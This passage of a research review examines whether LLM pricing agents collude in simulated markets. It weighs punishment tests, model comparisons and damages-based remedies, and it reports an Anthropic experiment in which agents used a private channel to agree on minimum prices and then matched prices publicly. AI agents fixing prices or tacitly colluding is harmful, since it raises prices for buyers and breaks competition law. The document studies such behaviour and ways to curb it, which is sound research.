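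The second kind of evidence is a regression of each agent's price on its rival's previous price. According to the estimates listed in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), when the rival's price was lower by 1, the agent's next price was lower by 0.10 with the first prompt and 0.02 with the second. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments. But a seller with no interest in punishing would respond to a cut of 1 by lowering its own price by 0.29–0.44, which is more than either estimate. Tran and Yu also got a positive estimate, 0.21, from a model instructed to care only about the current round. Ordinary price-following could therefore explain the regression results, although nobody has run the forced-cut test on the original GPT-4 agents.

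When Tran and Yu applied their test to nine prompted models or settings in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a forced 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their own results hold for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu's sessions lasted 100 rounds instead of 300, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, so longer runs might show higher or lower prices.

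Lee tested inexpensive models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 rounds, and each combination of models had 20 runs. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of monopoly gain |
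|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Judged by profit alone, this market would look competitive, but its buyers were worse off than under a cartel. Similarly, in four of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half its competitive profit.

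Lee refers to all of this as collusion, but punishment seems to have played only a small part in holding prices up. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and took a larger share of the profit, apparently without provoking much retaliation. These undercuts arose naturally and could be as small as one cent, so the same sellers might have reacted to a deeper cut.

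The sellers' opening prices and when they stopped adjusting them mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then these two models almost stopped changing them. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The market with one seller from each model came close to competitive prices, but the mix of Gemini and Claude was the most profitable of all for sellers. Lee notes that no mixed market differs significantly from the single-model markets of the models in it under the main test, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

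Bichler and colleagues found that the information agents receive can determine whether they keep prices high. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that saw summaries of their results, and every 25 or 50 rounds chose a range of prices with a probability for each, moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Each condition had only five runs, and these varied a lot, so the direction of the effects is better supported than their size.

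Sellers may want such agents even if the agents don't raise prices. Against four standard learning algorithms, the agents that saw summaries earned 71–72% of all profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting algorithms that were slow to adjust.

### Agents that can talk, and evidence from real markets

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. This is explicit price-fixing, which competition law targets directly.

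Anthropic also writes that the agents still colluded after it removed the private channel, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This is weaker evidence, because competing sellers of identical products also end up at the same price, just above cost. Matching shows collusion only if the price is high. For this experiment, Anthropic doesn't report price levels, the number of runs, or whether the agents punished a seller who broke the agreement. Anthropic also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate but all defected at the same time, so a channel doesn't guarantee cooperation.

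All of these experiments with language models took place in simulated markets, and the evidence from real markets concerns other pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Another study found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. We can't infer from these results what language-model agents would do, but they suggest that the concern isn't limited to simulations. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, though adoption alone doesn't show that prices rose.

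A forced-cut test would be harder to run on deployed agents because it requires a copy of the market. Tran and Yu suggest testing the agent in a replica, or comparing markets where one seller cuts its price with similar markets where it doesn't.

### Fines, damages and new sellers

A regulator can make a cartel less profitable by fining its members. Suppose the expected fine is $f$ per round for as long as the cartel holds, and a seller that breaks away stops paying it. With the earlier profits of 5, 3 and 1, the required patience becomes

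$$\frac{5 - (3 - f)}{5 - 1} = \frac{2 + f}{4}$$

An expected fine of 1 raises the threshold discount factor from 0.5 to 0.75, and at an expected fine of 2, no seller with a discount factor below 1 would stay in the cartel. A large enough fixed fine can therefore prevent a cartel, but a smaller one gives members little reason to lower their prices, because the fine is the same at a price of 1.60 as at 1.90.

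When damages grow with the overcharge, every price increase raises the amount a cartel may have to pay. Garra summarises a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone do not change a cartel's long-run price, but larger damages or a higher chance of detection lower it.

Garra tested a version of these damages on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-firm game. After each round, a seller saw its profit with a penalty already taken off:

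$$\text{profit shown} = \text{actual profit} - \phi X$$

Here $X$ is the overcharge the seller has built up by pricing above the competitive level, and $\phi$ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average market price. Nobody told the agents the formula, so they could only notice that high prices earned less than before.

Garra compared this with a warning in the prompt that the market was under observation, and with a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. Each row of the table covers seven runs with the prompt that produced higher prices.

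| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Growing damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

Damages worked better than the warning, and adding a third seller lowered prices the most. But the experiment has no fixed-fine condition, so the argument for damages over fixed fines depends on Harrington's theory. The gap between damages and the warning is also uncertain, because each row covers only seven runs of one model. Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts under each measure, not the measures with each other.

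The results don't show that any of these measures broke up a cartel, because Garra did not force price cuts to see whether the agents punished them. Damages make a high price less profitable for each seller on its own, so they would also lower a price that no seller was enforcing. That helps buyers, since a regulator wouldn't have to prove collusion first. Adding a third seller increases ordinary competition, which pushed prices slightly below the competitive level, and a regulator may not want that.

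A developer could build the same kind of damages into the training reward. The damages would depend on the prices the agent charged in each attempt, so they would differ within a GRPO group and would not cancel out as SEPO's shared collusion penalty does. But the developer would need an estimate of the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the demand formula, which a seller in a real market doesn't know.
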